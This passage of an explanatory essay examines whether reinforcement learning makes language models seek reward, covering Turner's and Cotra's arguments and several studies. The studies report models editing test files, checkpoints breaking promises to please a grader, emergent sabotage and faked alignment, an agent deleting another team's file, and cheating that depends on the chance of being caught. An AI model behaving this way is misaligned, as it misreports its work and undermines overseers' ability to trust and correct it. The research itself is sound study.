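3. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent already has them and they help to produce rewarded actions. A robot early in training has no more reason to think "this will bring reward" than to think "this will make the wall blue".
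4. By the time the robot understands its reward button, it already cares about other things. Pressing the button would train it to press the button again, at the expense of those other things, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner concluded that reward would probably not be a trained agent's main aim, and that anyone who predicts otherwise has to explain how that aim would arise. He did not rule out such an agent, because some people seem to pursue pleasure for its own sake. He also expected capable agents to care about reward to some degree.

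Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. The corridor agents that learned to head for the exit earned the same reward in training as those that learned to walk forward, and an agent that wanted the number 10 would have earned it too. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people do not try to maximise their number of descendants.

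This reply shows that an agent selected by training need not want reward, but it doesn't make reward-seeking unlikely. If training cannot distinguish the three agents, it cannot remove the one that wants reward itself. Which one emerges depends on what the model was already disposed to learn.

A more technical objection is based on theorems guaranteeing that some algorithms find the policy with the highest return. If tampering with the reward brings the highest return, the agent should eventually tamper. Turner answered that such theorems require the agent to try every action, often many times. A real agent that did this would soon destroy itself, and a cautious one might never try tampering.

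Whether a trained model pursues reward may depend more on the algorithm than this answer suggests. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target*, a question posted on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent that by definition chooses the action with the highest expected reward, would seek reward. An agent that plans by searching for the highest predicted reward is more like AIXI than a policy network is.

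### Models that have read about reward

The third premise is much weaker for language models than for robots, because language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward hacking before their own reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged this in 2025 and withdrew the part of his argument that relied on agents not knowing about reward early in training. He also suggested that models might learn from their training text that clever AI systems pursue reward, and then behave that way themselves.

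Ajeya Cotra set out the opposing case in 2022. She imagined a capable model that understands how its training works and learns from human ratings on many kinds of task. The raters sometimes make mistakes, so doing what the designers want sometimes scores lower than telling the raters what they want to hear. A model that predicts the raters' judgements and aims for them can score as well as an honest model when the raters are right and higher when they are wrong, so training favours it.

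In 2023 Joe Carlsmith distinguished different motives for seeking reward during training. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, or it might have another goal and pursue reward so that training does not change that goal. The two kinds of model could behave identically during training, but the second would have no reason to keep pleasing its graders once they could no longer modify it.

Cotra's argument depends on the model being able to predict its graders accurately. A simple habit of doing the task may be easier to learn and may score nearly as well. But habits learned on coding tasks help mainly with coding, while working out what a grader wants helps on every task, so a broad mixture of training tasks reinforces it more often. Turner noted this possibility in 2022.

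By 2025 language models were often hacking their rewards, and some people took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. He replied that hard-coding the answers to a test is an unintended way of passing it, and does not show that the model cares about the number it receives for passing. A model's statement that it wants a high reward is also weak evidence of this, because the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AI systems, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or stating its final aim.

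Turner said he would change his mind if a model that could either get reward or complete the task, but not both, chose reward in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks. The model would also have to interfere with the reward process itself, and to have developed this behaviour in ordinary training, without instructions or examples. He predicted that this would not happen. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards reward tampering, the model altered its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

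This is a demanding test, because a model could give its developers good reason to worry without ever interfering with the reward process. It could do whatever it thinks its grader wants, against its developers' wishes.

There is now some evidence that language models have the thoughts about reward that Turner's robot lacked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarises Anthropic's published findings about its Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, so by Turner's own argument,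 training will strengthen it.

Researchers may eventually be able to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo hopes that measurements will give people a common basis for testing arguments like Turner's and Cotra's, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

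### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a competent reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that tries to do what its developers want. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

The simplest way is to say so in the prompt, but capable models tend to suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues describe one case in which a model sided with users against the grader because it thought graders would reward this. OpenAI, whose researchers ran the study with Apollo Research, considers such experiments unreliable measurements.

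Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through further training, a method known as synthetic document finetuning. One version of their experiment concerns two ways of building a list in Python, a compact expression called a list comprehension and an explicit loop. Neither is better in general. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and another authority, such as users, prefers loops.
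2. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents for each authority, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. One copy of the model being tested trains on these documents, and another copy trains on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each one uses comprehensions.

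The documents describe what each authority prefers but never how AI models respond, so the copies cannot simply imitate behaviour they have read about.

The second authority was added because of a problem in early trials. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law preferred comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions. In the same way, a model whose only goal is to help users might copy the grader's preference because it assumes users share it. If the documents state that users want the opposite, this explanation no longer works.

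Suppose R is the rate at which a copy uses comprehensions. The measure of reward-seeking is then

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers first convert each rate to log-odds, ln[R/(1 − R)], because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

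They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

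The method did less well with the version trained to please users. On three other sets of tasks, that version appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training had not fully worked, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. The trained version had still moved towards users compared with the original, as intended. Changes between versions are therefore more reliable than the gap between grader and users in a single version, which might reflect one authority's documents being more convincing than the other's.

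### What changed during o3's training

The main experiments used four checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader opposed. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. Those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply absorbed all documents better.

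The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on one set of agentic tasks. It was smaller on two other sets that the researchers examined closely, and the evidence was mixed. They do not know why, though the models may have remembered the documents less often on those two sets.

A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

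| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint followed the grader rather than the leadership in both conditions, even when this meant being honest and failing the task.

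The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate of breaking the promise before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed it. The difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had a general effect.

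In one run from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that the task was impossible, concluded that the unit tests would fail, and broke its promise. The researchers picked this example for its clarity. They found a similar difference between the two checkpoints on a second task, in which the model has to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

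These results are strong evidence that this model's beliefs about its grader affected its behavior, and that the effect grew during training. They do not show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, so their measure cannot distinguish Carlsmith's two motives. The late checkpoint would not pass Turner's test either, because it broke a promise to complete a task but did not interfere with the reward process.

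### Reward hackers and the Olmo result

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to hack, and which had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The table shows the average gap in favour of the grader when models chose between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks.

| Model | Original | After training that rewarded hacking |
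|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, and the hacking was unrelated to list comprehensions. If the models had learned only a narrow trick, they probably would not have started following the grader's preferences in coding style. The difference between the two models also fits Redwood's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking more readily. Kimi comes from a different company, so documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership may have affected it less.

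The study's evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from only one run of one family of models, and most of its tasks were short and simple. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers compared the grader with only a few authorities, so something they did not test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the models more than the grader does.

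They also warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. In December 2026, a participant in a course on AI safety research, writing as vigji (2026), reported such a result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*. The participant tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers.

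Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough to reveal that tendency. The first explanation is plausible, since Olmo 3 probably received far less reinforcement learning than o3. The result is still evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks soon makes a model seek reward.

*Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence through Training of Olmo 3* cites a comparison of two versions of Olmo that differed only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The version with more training was about twice as likely to mention that it was being evaluated. A reward-seeking model would need to notice when it is being tested, but a model can also notice this without caring what the grader wants.

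### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack could change a model's behaviour far outside the tasks where it hacked. They described ways to cheat to a model, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, although nobody had rewarded these other behaviours.

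Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. The researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, which cheating with permission does not.

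Both models earned their reward by cheating but turned out very differently, so knowing which actions earned reward is not enough to predict what a model will learn to pursue. This supports the second premise of Turner's argument, that an update strengthens the computations behind an action, including how the model interpreted the action. The result is less reassuring about outcomes, because the strengthened computations in the first model led to sabotage.

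Højmark and colleagues consider inoculation prompting a partial remedy, citing later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour. Models trained this way may behave well in most situations but badly in ones that resemble their training.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Some of their models also became misaligned after learning to hack. The most extreme examples came from models whose prompts described the hacks, but some models trained on synthetic documents misbehaved more often overall. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on such documents was among the most misaligned.

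This is compatible with the negative result on Olmo 3, because Golechha and colleagues studied models that had learned to hack, while vigji tested checkpoints from Olmo's ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues also found a much larger gap in gpt-oss-120b after it had learned to hack. The experiments suggest that it matters a great deal whether training rewards behaviour that the model recognises as cheating.

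### Why a low cheating rate does not reveal a model's aims

Some of the newest models rarely cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
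| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent could do that out of carelessness rather than to raise its score.

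The differences matter to anyone choosing a model, because cheating does harm whatever the motive. Cawley (2026) warns in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that such cheating is a bad sign for work where more is at stake. That is a reasonable inference about a model that cheats often, but a low rate of cheating is much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted when the stakes are high.

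Suppose a reward-seeking model gains 20 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 100 if a grader catches it. Cheating raises its expected score only if the chance of being caught is below one in six. If the model thinks the chance is higher than that in every test scenario, it never cheats, and it gets the same perfect result as a model with no interest in the score. The two behave differently only when the reward-seeker believes that nobody is checking or that the grader is easy to fool.

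Meinke argues that this makes reward-seeking more dangerous than the older kind of hacking. He cites an incident in which AI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Training had surely never rewarded such a break-in, so he attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. He also believes that most current models seek reward. The controlled experiments don't establish this, since they cover few models and the effect did not appear in Olmo 3.

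Measured rates of cheating also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and checked each of the 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Across the prompts, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

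The models' aims presumably did not change between prompts. Some may have cheated less because they now understood what the user wanted, and others because they expected to fail if caught; the lower rate is compatible with both. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more after a warning.

A high rate is just as ambiguous. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have learned a few bad habits that happen to suit Gray Swan's scenarios, much as the boat learned to circle, or it may be working out what the scorer will accept. To find out, a tester would have to change what the model believes about the scorer and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in only 9% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and a tester who saw only that result could not have predicted the 87%.
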